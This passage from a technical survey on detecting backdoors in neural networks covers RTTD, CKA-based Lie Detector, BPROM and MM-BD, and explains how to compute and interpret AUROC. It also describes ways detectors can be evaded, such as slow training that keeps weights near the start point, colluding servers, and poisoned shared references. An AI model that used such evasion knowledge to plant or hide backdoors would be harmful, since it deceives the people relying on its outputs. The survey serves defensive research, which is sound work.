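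Jia and colleagues ran this test 15 times, each time with eight honest servers and eight malicious ones, whose attacks included BadNets, WaNet and Adaptive-Blend. RTTD classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server. But it may be detecting any departure from the agreed training rather than backdoors specifically. For one attack, the distance from clean networks stayed large even when the backdoor worked no better than chance.

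The method needs about six honest servers to reach 95% accuracy. This holds whether there are eight servers in total or 22, because malicious servers with different backdoors do not cluster together. Five servers give too few distances for the statistical test, so in that case Jia and colleagues replaced it with an outlier rule. The rule made no mistakes, but they say its cut-off is arbitrary and may not suit other settings.

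RTTD also checks only the stretches of training that the customer repeats. The CIFAR-10 training had 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. If the customer repeated nine of them on all 16 servers, a single tampered step would have a 20% chance of falling in a repeated stretch, and the extra work would equal three full training runs. However, a backdoor from a single step may not last, since later training can erase it.

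Even with the same starting weights, the honest servers' networks drifted too far apart to form a tight cluster when the team raised the learning rate tenfold, and RTTD became unreliable. A distance based on the weights is easier to fool, because a malicious server can train slowly and keep its weights near the starting point. Zest and the CKA measure described below resisted this attack.

Many fine-tuned language models also share a starting point because they descend from a public base model. *EntropyScan* (2026), a detector for models that take both pictures and text, can use the original base model as its clean reference. *BackFlush* (2026) tests the suspect model and a clean baseline on examples of a new, artificial trigger, and flags the suspect if its initial loss is much lower than the baseline's, on the premise that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. Ordinary differences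 in training can still cause false positives. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), two clean models exceeded the detection threshold just because their learning rate was a quarter of the usual one.

### Centred kernel alignment

When networks start from different weights, the similarity measure has to ignore differences caused by random initialization. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common choice. It compares representations, meaning the activations of one layer for a set of pictures, without matching individual neurons. It computes how similar each picture is to every other picture within each network, then measures how closely the two sets of similarities match.

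Let X hold the activations of one network, with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold those of the other network for the same pictures. After subtracting the average from each column, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

For example, take four pictures and three possible neurons, each of which responds to one property:

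| Picture | Animal | Green | Near water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Truck | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ship | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Network A has the neurons "animal" and "green". Network B has the same two in the opposite order, and its CKA with A is 32/32 = 1. Network C has "animal" and "near water", so it shares one of its two features with A. The only non-zero entry of YᵀX is the dot product of the two "animal" columns, which is 4, so the numerator is 16. Both factors in the denominator are √32, so the CKA between A and C is 16/32 = 0.5.

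CKA also stays the same if the whole set of features is rotated or multiplied by a constant. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, tested whether it can match layers between networks that differ only in their random initialization. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10 and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 15.1% for measures based on canonical correlation, an older technique. This is good evidence that CKA captures something the copies have in common. It does not show that clean networks always have a CKA near 1, because the corresponding layer only had to be more similar than the other layers.

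### Two providers and no clean reference

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, use CKA to compare two models from independent providers, neither of which the customer trusts. (This is a different team from the one that developed MM-BD.) On ordinary pictures a backdoored model should look much like a clean one, so their detector searches for a picture change that drives the two apart:

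1. Start with a patch and a mask, combined as in the patch formula for BadNets, and apply them to clean pictures.
2. Adjust both so that the two models' representations become less similar, the suspect's output moves towards an attacker's target, and the patch stays small. (The published loss adds 1 − CKA and minimises it, which would make the representations more similar, so one sign must be wrong.)
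3. Fine-tune each model on 10% of the clean data.
4. Flag a model if fine-tuning lowers the success rate of the recovered patch by more than 20 percentage points.

The last two steps are there because a search like this can also find patches that fool a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data tends to weaken a real backdoor, so a large drop in the patch's success suggests that someone planted the backdoor. In six tests, the detector wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models without this check and none with it.

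Wang and colleagues report a detection success rate of 100% and an FPR of 0% for BadNets, Blend and ISSBA on CIFAR-10, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks per attack. For LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, the success rate was 90% to 95% and the FPR was 0% to 10%. They also measured CKA at four depths, in a ResNet-18 and in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions:

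| Layer | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, backdoored | CLIP, clean | CLIP, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.314 |

The clean models also become less similar in the later layers, but similarity falls much further for the backdoored ones. Wang and colleagues therefore use the fourth layer.

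The customer supplies the data and does not need a model known to be clean. In this set-up the customer also specifies the architecture, although CKA can compare layers of different widths. The detector works only if the two providers have not planted the same backdoor, and in the tests the attacker does not know how the customer will check the models.

### Similar representations and similar behaviour

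Wang and colleagues justify using CKA with what they call a theorem. It states that the CKA of two models is proportional to how consistently they perform, so a higher value implies more similar decisions. The literature does not support a rule this general.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, by Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), is one of the studies they cite for CKA. It compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. On datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers, models with similar representations also had similar accuracy. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations.

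CKA can also change when behaviour does not. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that started with two identical sets of representations. Moving one example in one set reduced the CKA almost to zero, while the classes remained just as easy to separate. This is a particular risk for a detector that searches for inputs with low CKA, and it may have contributed to Lie Detector's false alarms before the fine-tuning check.

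The opposite error, a high CKA between unrelated representations, can come from the formula itself. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two independent sets of random features for 200 samples, with 8,192 features each. Their CKA should have been close to 0 but was 0.976. With so many random features, different samples have almost no similarity to each other, so both sets' similarity tables have large values on the diagonal, where each sample is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere. This shared pattern produces a high CKA.

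The size of the error is easy to estimate. For n samples and d random features, the diagonals contribute about nd² to the numerator, and the denominator is about nd² + n²d. The CKA is therefore roughly

d / (d + n)

which is 8,192/8,392 = 0.976 in Tang and colleagues' example. Lie Detector draws about 1,000 pictures and uses the same uncorrected formula. With 512 random features per picture, two unrelated networks would score about 0.34, and more if every position in the feature maps counted as a separate feature. The features of trained networks are not random, and much of their variation lies along a few directions, so the actual bias is probably smaller. It would make a backdoored model look too similar to a clean one, so it would tend to cause missed backdoors, not false alarms. It also means that a CKA threshold chosen for one layer and sample size may not suit another.

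Tang and colleagues removed most of the bias by leaving out each sample's similarity to itself, which lowered the 0.976 to 0.001. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) had already recommended this kind of correction. But Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that no estimator of CKA can be entirely unbiased, and propose a related distance with an unbiased estimator. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a popular correction can give values far too low when researchers record only some of the neurons. This is a bigger problem for brain recordings than for a network whose activations are all available.

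The theorem still fails when the bias is corrected. Tang and colleagues compared seven language models that were not derived from one another, and the corrected CKAs still ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. With random weights in the same architectures, most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, so training had made the models more alike. The small model Qwen3-1.7b was slightly more similar to Qwen2.5-7b than to the version of itself trained to follow instructions (0.685 against 0.674).

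Lie Detector can work even if the theorem is false. It only needs a backdoor to lower CKA on images containing the trigger by more than different random initializations do, and the table of layers supports this for the models tested. The final decision also depends on behaviour, namely how often the recovered patch still works after fine-tuning. The evidence shows that a model's high CKA with another model is not enough to clear it.

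### When the references carry the same backdoor

The distance between a suspect network and the reference networks can only reveal a backdoor that the references lack. The mystery shopping authority trains its own references, so a dishonest company cannot tamper with them. But if the authority's dataset contained poisoned pictures, the references would learn the same backdoor as the suspect, and the distance would remain small.

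If the two models compared by Lie Detector have different backdoors, each trigger should still make their representations differ, since it affects only one of them. If both models have the same backdoor, the trigger should change their representations in similar ways, and the CKA term would steer the search away from it. The search might still find the trigger through its effect on the output, and the fine-tuning check could then flag both models. Wang and colleagues list two backdoored models as a possible outcome but do not report separate results for that case.

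Jia and colleagues tested collusion by having three servers each return five networks, with the one malicious server returning the same backdoored network every time. RTTD still identified the malicious server, because ten of the 15 networks came from honest servers. The researchers warn that RTTD would make many errors if colluding servers equalled or outnumbered honest ones. In the example with 16 servers, eight colluders that returned identical networks would produce 28 distances of zero. RTTD would treat these as the honest cluster, accept the eight malicious servers and flag the eight honest ones.

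This problem can arise even if the providers do not conspire. In some of Jia and colleagues' runs, the weights that the customer sent out already contained a backdoor. RTTD correctly cleared the servers that trained honestly from those weights, but the networks they returned could still carry the old backdoor. The same could happen if several providers started from one poisoned public model or downloaded the same poisoned dataset. Hiring more such providers would then add no clean reference models.

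## Computing an AUROC for a detector and reading it

Each detector in the previous sections outputs a score, such as a PSU, a ratio of two confidences or a distance from clean networks. Turning the score into a decision requires a threshold, and the error rates depend on which threshold is chosen. AUROC measures how well the scores separate bad items from clean ones across all thresholds, so researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold for each.

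### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose a detector scores eight models. The four clean ones get 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and the four backdoored ones get 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoored models but also raises more false alarms:

| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
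| 0.65 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR, with one point for each threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Random guessing gives a diagonal line between these corners, and a perfect detector's curve passes through the top left. AUROC is the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

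Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 16 ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one. The backdoored model with a score of 0.30 outscores two of the clean models, the one with 0.55 outscores three, and the other two outscore all four. That makes 13 correctly ranked pairs out of 16, or 0.81. The area under the curve is the same because each clean model adds a column that is a quarter of the graph wide and as high as the share of backdoored models that outscore it. The heights are 2/4, 3/4, 1 and 1, which average 0.81.

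Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. In their example, a reader rated CT images from 109 patients, 51 with disease and 58 without, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The AUROC was 0.893, so the image from a randomly chosen patient with disease would get a higher rating than the image from a randomly chosen patient without it about 89% of the time, counting each tie as half.

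The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm leaves the AUROC unchanged, so two detectors can be compared even if one measures entropy in bits and the other measures a ratio of confidences.

### What the detector ranked

A pair can be two models, two inputs or two training images, and Huang and colleagues' main comparison includes all three kinds. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets attack, SCAn, which ranks training images, has an AUROC of 0.985; STRIP, which ranks inputs, has 0.937; and MM-BD, which ranks networks, has 0.867.

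An input-level AUROC also depends on the network having a backdoor, as the BadNets figures for TeCo and SCALE-UP showed earlier. The same contrast between backdoored and clean models holds for two other attacks:

| Detector | Attack | AUROC, backdoored model | AUROC, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | BadNets | 0.811 | 0.451 |
| TeCo | Blend | 0.726 | 0.395 |
| TeCo | WaNet | 0.935 | 0.441 |
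| SCALE-UP | BadNets | 0.788 | 0.510 |
| SCALE-UP | Blend | 0.769 | 0.464 |
| SCALE-UP | WaNet | 0.777 | 0.425 |

On the clean model, which has no backdoor, five of the six AUROCs are below 0.5, so pictures with the trigger tended to get slightly lower suspicion scores than unaltered ones. A patch, overlay or warp may make a picture a little harder to classify, so its prediction changes more easily.

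### Ties and yes/no verdicts

When two items have the same score, the detector has not ranked them, and the usual rule counts the pair as half correct. For n_b bad items with scores b and n_c clean items with scores c,

AUROC = (1 / n_b·n_c) · Σ Σ S(b, c)

where S is 1 if b > c, ½ if b = c and 0 if b < c.

Ties are common when a score can take only a few values, as in SCALE-UP. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes how this detector scales an image by each whole number from 2 to 12. The score is the share of the 11 results that keep the original prediction, so it can take only 12 values. If half of the poisoned images and a tenth of the clean ones keep their prediction every time, 5% of all pairs of one poisoned and one clean image tie at the top score alone.

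The extreme case is a detector that reports only a verdict, scoring every item 1 or 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the eight models in the example give three hits, one miss, one false alarm and three correct passes. Of the 16 pairs, nine are in the right order, one is in the wrong order and six are tied. The AUROC is (9 + 3)/16 = 0.75, down from 0.81, although the detector has not changed. Other thresholds between the lowest and highest scores give either 0.75 or 0.625.

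Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that the AUROC of any yes/no predictor has a simple form:

AUROC = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

Here the AUROC is (0.75 + 1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.75. The ROC curve has only one measured point, joined to the two corners by straight lines. The lines suggest a range of trade-offs between hits and false alarms, but a user who has only the verdicts can't choose among them. Muschelli argues that such a predictor should be plotted as a single point.

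The AUROC can also depend on how the software counts ties. If ties count as zero instead of half, the AUROC of a yes/no predictor becomes TPR × (1 − FPR), which is 0.56 in the example. Muschelli ran one dataset through several statistical packages. Most, including Python's scikit-learn, returned 0.604. In Stata, one command returned 0.604 and another returned 0.364.

### MM-BD's repeated 0.867

Repeated values in a results table can be a sign that an AUROC was computed from yes-or-no verdicts rather than scores. Huang and colleagues tested MM-BD on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks, with 30 clean and 30 backdoored networks. Its AUROC is 0.633 for Blend and exactly 0.867 for each of the other seven. MM-BD produces a p-value for each network, so the researchers could have used it to rank all 60. There are 900 pairs of one clean and one backdoored network, so without ties the AUROC can take 901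 values, and seven attacks would be unlikely to give the same one.

With yes/no verdicts, far fewer values are possible. Muschelli's formula becomes

AUROC = (networks caught + 30 − false alarms) / 60

An AUROC of 0.867 is 52/60, so MM-BD's correct detections must outnumber its false alarms by 22. The best fit is that it caught all 30 backdoored networks and flagged 8 of the 30 clean ones.

This is an inference from the numbers, because the paper does not describe how the team computed MM-BD's AUROC. Catching 26 backdoored networks with 4 false alarms would also give 0.867, and Wang and colleagues had 4 false alarms among 30 clean CIFAR-10 networks when they tested MM-BD. But the clean networks were presumably the same for every attack, so the number of false alarms would be too. The seven AUROCs could then be equal only if MM-BD caught the same number of backdoored networks each time, which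 is much more likely if it caught them all than if it missed exactly four each time.

Other entries support the idea that MM-BD's AUROCs were computed from yes-or-no verdicts. Its 30 AUROCs in the CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet comparisons are all multiples of 1/30, to within rounding. Verdicts on 30 backdoored and 30 clean networks could also give odd multiples of 1/60, such as 53/60 (0.883), but none appear. The comparisons may therefore have used 15 of each, as in one of the paper's figures. The inferred rates would be the same, with every backdoored network caught and 27% of clean ones flagged.

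The same AUROC can also describe quite different performance. For Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-18, MM-BD's AUROCs range from 0.467 to 0.967. If the number of false alarms is the same for every attack, it must be 2 out of 30 to allow both extremes. Two attacks in that row have an AUROC of 0.867, which would then mean 24 networks caught and 2 false alarms. Catching 30 with 8 false alarms would give the same AUROC, but a platform checking thousands of uploads would much prefer the first result.

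Ranking the networks by p-value could have changed the CIFAR-10 result in either direction. If MM-BD caught all 30 backdoored networks and raised 8 false alarms, its verdicts determine the order of only 22/30 of the pairs of one backdoored and one clean network. The order of the rest depends on which network in each pair had the smaller p-value. The full AUROC could therefore be anything from 0.733 to 1, and the 0.867 computed from the verdicts is the midpoint of that range.

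STRIP's results show a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues allowed it an FPR of 10%, and a yes/no detector with that FPR cannot have an AUROC above (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. For the MobileViT architecture, six of STRIP's 14 AUROCs lie between 0.9495 and 0.9501. Some of its other AUROCs are higher, so the explanation is less certain than for MM-BD.

### Scores below 0.5

An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank clean items as more suspicious than bad ones. Activation Clustering has an AUROC of 0.255 against the TrojanNN attack on GTSRB, so the clean image had the higher suspicion score in about three-quarters of the pairs of one clean and one poisoned image. This detector splits the training images of each class into two groups according to the network's activations, and treats an unusually small group as suspicious. If clean images form small groups and poisoned images do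 not, the detector gives the clean images higher suspicion scores.

Reversing the sign of every score would turn 0.255 into 0.745. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* recommends a similar adjustment for medical predictors, taking the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC as a predictor's performance. That is reasonable when known cases can settle the direction before anyone uses the predictor, but a defender looking for an unknown backdoor has no such cases.

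A researcher who reverses the sign of the scores after seeing the result is therefore using the true labels to raise the detector's AUROC. A defender couldn't do the same, because no single direction works in every case. On CIFAR-10, Activation Clustering has an AUROC of 1.000 against the same attack, and reversing its scores there would make it rank every pair wrongly.

Choosing the better direction each time also makes useless detectors look useful. With 30 clean and 30 backdoored models, the AUROC of a detector that assigns random scores has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.075. If researchers always report the larger of the AUROC and 1 − AUROC, the average reported value rises to 0.56.

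A low AUROC sometimes comes from a sign error. In Huang and colleagues' ImageNet results, STRIP has an AUROC of exactly 0.0500 against both BadNets and TrojanNN. That is one minus 0.95, the AUROC expected from a STRIP detector with a 100% true positive rate and a 10% FPR, so someone may have reversed the verdicts. The remedy is to choose the score's direction from the detector's definition, or on separate calibration data, and then use it for every attack and dataset, as with the sign change for PSU.

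### How far an AUROC could be off

A test on another 60 networks would give a somewhat different AUROC. Hanley and McNeil estimate the size of this variation with a standard error. If A is the AUROC,

SE = √{ [ A(1 − A) + (n_b − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_c − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n_b·n_c) }

where Q₁ is the probability that two random bad items both outscore one random clean item, and Q₂ is the probability that one random bad item outscores two random clean ones. A reader who has only the published AUROC can use the approximations

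Q₁ = A / (2 − A)  and  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

These are exact for one family of score distributions, and Hanley and McNeil found that other families gave similar standard errors.

For an AUROC of 0.90 with 30 backdoored and 30 clean models, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.090, 0.237 and 1.236. Dividing their sum by 900 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.042. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.08, on either side of 0.90, so it runs from 0.82 to 0.98.

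Each network takes part in 30 of the 900 pairs, so one unusual network affects all 30. Treating the pairs as 900 separate tests would give a standard error of only 0.01, which is too small. Halving the actual standard error takes about four times as many networks, or 120 of each kind.

When the AUROC is near 1, a symmetric interval can include impossible values. An AUROC of 0.97 from the same 60 models has a standard error of 0.023, so the interval would extend past 1. At an AUROC of 1.000, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a detector that separates 60 models perfectly may still make errors on others. If it caught all 30 backdoored models at a threshold fixed beforehand, its true TPR could still be as low as 88%, the lower limit of the exact 95% interval for 30 successes in 30 trials.

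Comparing two detectors takes more models than most studies use. According to Hanley and McNeil, a study needs 176 bad and 176 clean items per detector for an 80% chance of showing that a true AUROC of 0.90 is better than one of 0.825, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Telling 0.95 from 0.90 takes 228 of each. By the same calculation, a study with 30 of each has only about a 23% chance of telling 0.90 from 0.825. These numbers apply when each detector is tested on a separate set of items. Running both detectors on the same models and analysing the results in pairs gives a more powerful test.

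Training-sample detectors can be scored on far more examples, which reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of images. With 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean images, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.90 is about 0.003. If one trained network produced all the scores, this figure leaves out how much the AUROC would change if the defender retrained the network from a different random start. A study can measure that variation only by repeating the training.

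### Performance at low false positive rates

AUROC is also the average TPR over all possible FPRs, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains. The average gives equal weight to an FPR of 1% and an FPR of 90%, and half of the range is above 50%, where the detector rejects most legitimate items and nobody would use it.

Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.90 and behave very differently. Suppose detector A scores 80% of bad items above every clean item, and scores the other 20% as though they were clean. Detector B scores 10% of clean items above every bad item, and the other 90% below every bad item.

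| FPR | TPR of detector A | TPR of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 81% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 100% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

Detector B is useless for a system that checks every picture from a car's camera, but it is the better choice for a laboratory that can examine a fifth of its models by hand.

One remedy is the partial area, which is the area under the curve within a chosen range of FPRs, such as 0% to 5%. Another is to state the TPR at a low FPR. Both need enough clean items. With 30 clean models, a single false alarm is an FPR of 3.3%, so the test can't measure performance at 1%. Even with 100 clean models, the result at an FPR of 1% would depend on a single model.

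A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee that the detector's usual threshold works. In Huang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with Adaptive-Blend, SCAn has an AUROC of 0.815 but an F1 score of 0.000. F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged items that are bad, and it is zero only if the detector catches nothing. SCAn's scores partly separated the poisoned images from the clean ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place to catch them.

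### When backdoors are rare

Most studies of model-level detection test similar numbers of clean and backdoored models, but on a real platform nearly all models may be clean. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of backdoored models, because it compares one backdoored model with one clean model at a time. However, at the same detection threshold, a larger share of alarms will be false when backdoored models are rare.

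Suppose 10 of the 1,000 models on a platform have backdoors, and a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. It should flag 9.5 backdoored models and 49.5 clean ones on average. Precision is 9.5/59, or 16%, so only about one alarm in six is real. In general,

precision = π·TPR / [ π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR ]

where π is the share of items that are bad. In a test with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, π is 0.5 and the same detector has a precision of 95%.

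For half of the alarms on this platform to be real, the FPR would have to fall to just under 1%. At the rates inferred for MM-BD on CIFAR-10, the detector would catch all 10 backdoored models but also flag about 264 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 27 would be real.

The detector in the example is still useful for ruling models out. A model has a 1 in 100 chance of having a backdoor before the test, and about a 1 in 1,900 chance after passing it. A platform could run a fast detector on every model and use a slower method on the 59 it flags, provided the second method doesn't make the same mistakes.

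Hanley and McNeil warned in 1982 that AUROC measures only how well a test can discriminate. A decision also depends on how common the disease is and how much harm each kind of error does. For example, a backdoored traffic-sign classifier may be dangerous enough to justify investigating five clean models for every backdoored one, but rejecting five legitimate pictures for every triggered one would be harder to accept if a person had to deal with each rejection.

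*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023) objects that AUROC gives no information about precision. MCC is the correlation between a detector's verdicts and the truth. For a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, it is 0.90 when half of the models have backdoors and 0.38 when 1% do. MCC therefore reflects how rare backdoors are, but because it depends on a threshold and on the proportion of backdoored models in the test set, it can't replace AUROC for comparing rankings between studies. F1 also depends on both. A detector that flags every model has an F1 of 0.67 when half of the models have backdoors and 0.02 when 1% do.

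### What to report beside the AUROC

A reader needs several other figures to judge a detector:

- what the detector ranked, and how many bad and clean items there were
- whether the AUROC comes from scores or verdicts, and which direction counts as suspicious
- a confidence interval, and the variation between separately trained networks where one network produces many scores
- the TPR at FPRs a defender could accept, such as 1% and 5%, if there are enough clean items to measure them
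- the TPR and FPR at the threshold the defender would actually use, chosen without seeing the test labels
- the expected precision for a stated share of bad items

Input-level studies should also report results on a clean model, where the FPR is the fraction of legitimate pictures a defender would reject for no benefit.

Pal and colleagues report the TPR and FPR beside the AUROC for their training-sample detector. They object to methods that produce only scores, because the user must then guess a threshold or know the poisoning rate to set one. Their method splits the data into clean and poisoned images automatically, so its TPR and FPR describe a decision that a defender could make in practice.

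Extra metrics also expose errors. For SCAn against WaNet on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.498 in one table and an F1 of 0.935 in another. An F1 that high requires a TPR of at least 88% and few false alarms. If there were at least as many clean items as bad ones, the AUROC could not be below about 0.86, so the two results could not come from the same scores. The AUROC is probably wrong, because nine of the 11 detectors in the AUROC table have identical results for WaNet and another attack, BPP, on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. This looks like a copying error.

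## Comparing detectors across datasets and architectures

A detector's AUROC on one dataset is a poor predictor of its AUROC on another. When Huang and colleagues tested seven detectors on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, Activation Clustering came second on CIFAR-10 and last on Tiny ImageNet. Their full comparison is unusually wide, with 13 detectors, five datasets and four architectures, and they ran it to evaluate their own detector, BPROM.

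### How BPROM tests a model

BPROM classifies a whole model as clean or backdoored by how well it adapts to an unrelated task. The model's weights stay fixed, and the adaptation is done with a visual prompt, a border of adjustable pixels around each picture. With the right border, a network trained on photographs can classify handwritten digits, where each digit is assigned to one of the network's original classes.

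Huang and colleagues argue that in a backdoored network, the target class borders every other class, and that this distorted layout makes a good prompt harder to find. In their tests, CIFAR-10 networks with one target class reached 33% accuracy on the new task, and networks with two reached 24%. For GTSRB networks, the figures were 27% and 20%. An accuracy that is normal for one dataset may therefore be suspicious for another, so BPROM learns what to expect from examples:

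1. Take 1% to 10% of the test images for the suspect's task and train about 20 "shadow models" on them, half clean and half with a backdoor.
2. Learn a prompt for each shadow model that makes it classify STL-10, a ten-class set of photographs.
3. Show every prompted shadow model the same STL-10 pictures and join its confidences into one long list.
4. Train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish the clean models' lists from the backdoored models' lists.
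5. Learn a prompt for the suspect using only queries, and give its list of confidences to the random forest.

The backdoored shadow models need only one kind of attack, such as BadNets. Preparing BPROM with 20 ResNet-18 shadow models took 4.8 hours.

### From CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet

The table shows average AUROCs for ResNet-18. Confusion Training trains a network on the suspect data mixed with randomly labelled clean images, so that the backdoor is the main pattern the network can still learn.

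The first number in each cell is the published average, which covers eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but seven on Tiny ImageNet. It includes the BPP and WaNet results, which are duplicated, probably through a copying error (see the previous section). The same duplication affects eight of the nine detectors on Tiny ImageNet. The second number leaves out those two attacks and the one missing from Tiny ImageNet, so it covers the same five attacks on every dataset.

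| Detector | What it ranks | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPROM | Models | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.983 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.970 |
| Activation Clustering | Training images | 0.863 / 0.990 | 0.524 / 0.499 | 0.489 / 0.484 |
| Confusion Training | Training images | 0.840 / 0.945 | 0.844 / 0.958 | 0.760 / 0.863 |
| MM-BD | Models | 0.838 / 0.820 | 0.667 / 0.673 | 0.715 / 0.714 |
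| SCAn | Training images | 0.822 / 0.918 | 0.829 / 0.932 | 0.786 / 0.899 |
| Spectral Signature | Training images | 0.747 / 0.810 | 0.692 / 0.746 | 0.495 / 0.493 |
| STRIP | Inputs | 0.694 / 0.719 | 0.733 / 0.778 | 0.732 / 0.824 |

On the five shared attacks, Activation Clustering's AUROC falls from nearly perfect to chance. STRIP rises from last place on CIFAR-10 to fourth on the other two datasets, and its AUROC increases each time. Not every detector does worse on Tiny ImageNet, even though it is harder to classify.

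BPROM ranks first on all three datasets, but the paper reports its average AUROC inconsistently. For Tiny ImageNet, the text gives 0.899 and the table gives 0.979, which matches the individual results. For ImageNet, the text gives 0.9996 and the table gives 0.957. For GTSRB, two tables give different averages, 0.983 and 1.000, for what appears to be the same test.

The CIFAR-100 results are harder to use because the table labels them as AUROCs, but they look like F1 scores. Activation Clustering scores exactly 0.000 against four attacks, which would be very unusual for an AUROC but matches its typical F1 score on GTSRB.

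BPROM's result also depends on the dataset used for the prompt. When Huang and colleagues replaced STL-10 with photographs of house numbers, the average AUROC was 0.995 for CIFAR-10 networks but 0.900 for GTSRB networks. For WaNet on GTSRB, the AUROC was 0.500 and the F1 was 0.667, the same scores a detector would get by flagging every model. The GTSRB results don't support their conclusion that the choice of prompt dataset makes no significant difference.

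### Possible causes

Activation Clustering and MM-BD did worse on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. Lower accuracy cannot explain this, because the backdoored networks had clean accuracies of 95% to 97% on GTSRB and 93% to 94% on CIFAR-10. The attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time on both datasets.

The number of images per class may better explain Activation Clustering's results, because the method treats a group as suspicious only if it makes up less than 35% of its class. For BadNets, Blend and TrojanNN, the poisoning rate was 0.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on GTSRB. The target class therefore had 150 poisoned images and 5,000 genuine ones on CIFAR-10, so about 3% were poisoned. On GTSRB it had about 392 poisoned images and an average of 912 genuine ones, so about 30% were poisoned. In a GTSRB class with fewer than about 730 genuine images, the poisoned group would be too large to be treated as suspicious.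 The same would happen on Tiny ImageNet, which has 500 genuine images per class, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. This explanation is a conjecture, because Huang and colleagues did not vary class size separately. Because the poisoning rates differ, their comparison of CIFAR-10 with GTSRB is also partly a comparison of attacks.

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of the number of classes more directly. They report on TrojAI, a US government programme in which teams submitted model-level detectors for testing on hidden networks. For each detector, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict from a network's properties whether the detector would classify it correctly, then measured how much each property contributed to the prediction.

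Two rounds of image classification gave conflicting answers:

| | February 2021 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 288 | 216 |
| Detectors analysed | 14, from two teams | 96, from six teams |
| Number of classes | One team had more trouble with few classes, the other with many | 76.2% correct with fewer than 15 classes, 86.9% with more |
| Accuracy of the network | Less accurate networks were harder to judge | More accurate networks were harder to judge |

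Reese and colleagues give more weight to the 2022 round because its networks had a better balance of properties. They attribute the 2021 disagreement over the number of classes to the teams' methods. The 2022 result contradicts the idea that more classes always make detection harder. But the networks in each round differed in many ways at once, so these associations don't prove a cause.

Statistics designed to find a single unusual class may also transfer poorly. MM-BD did worse on GTSRB, possibly because the dataset's class sizes are uneven. Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 suggest this explanation, but it has not been tested on GTSRB.

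### From one architecture to another

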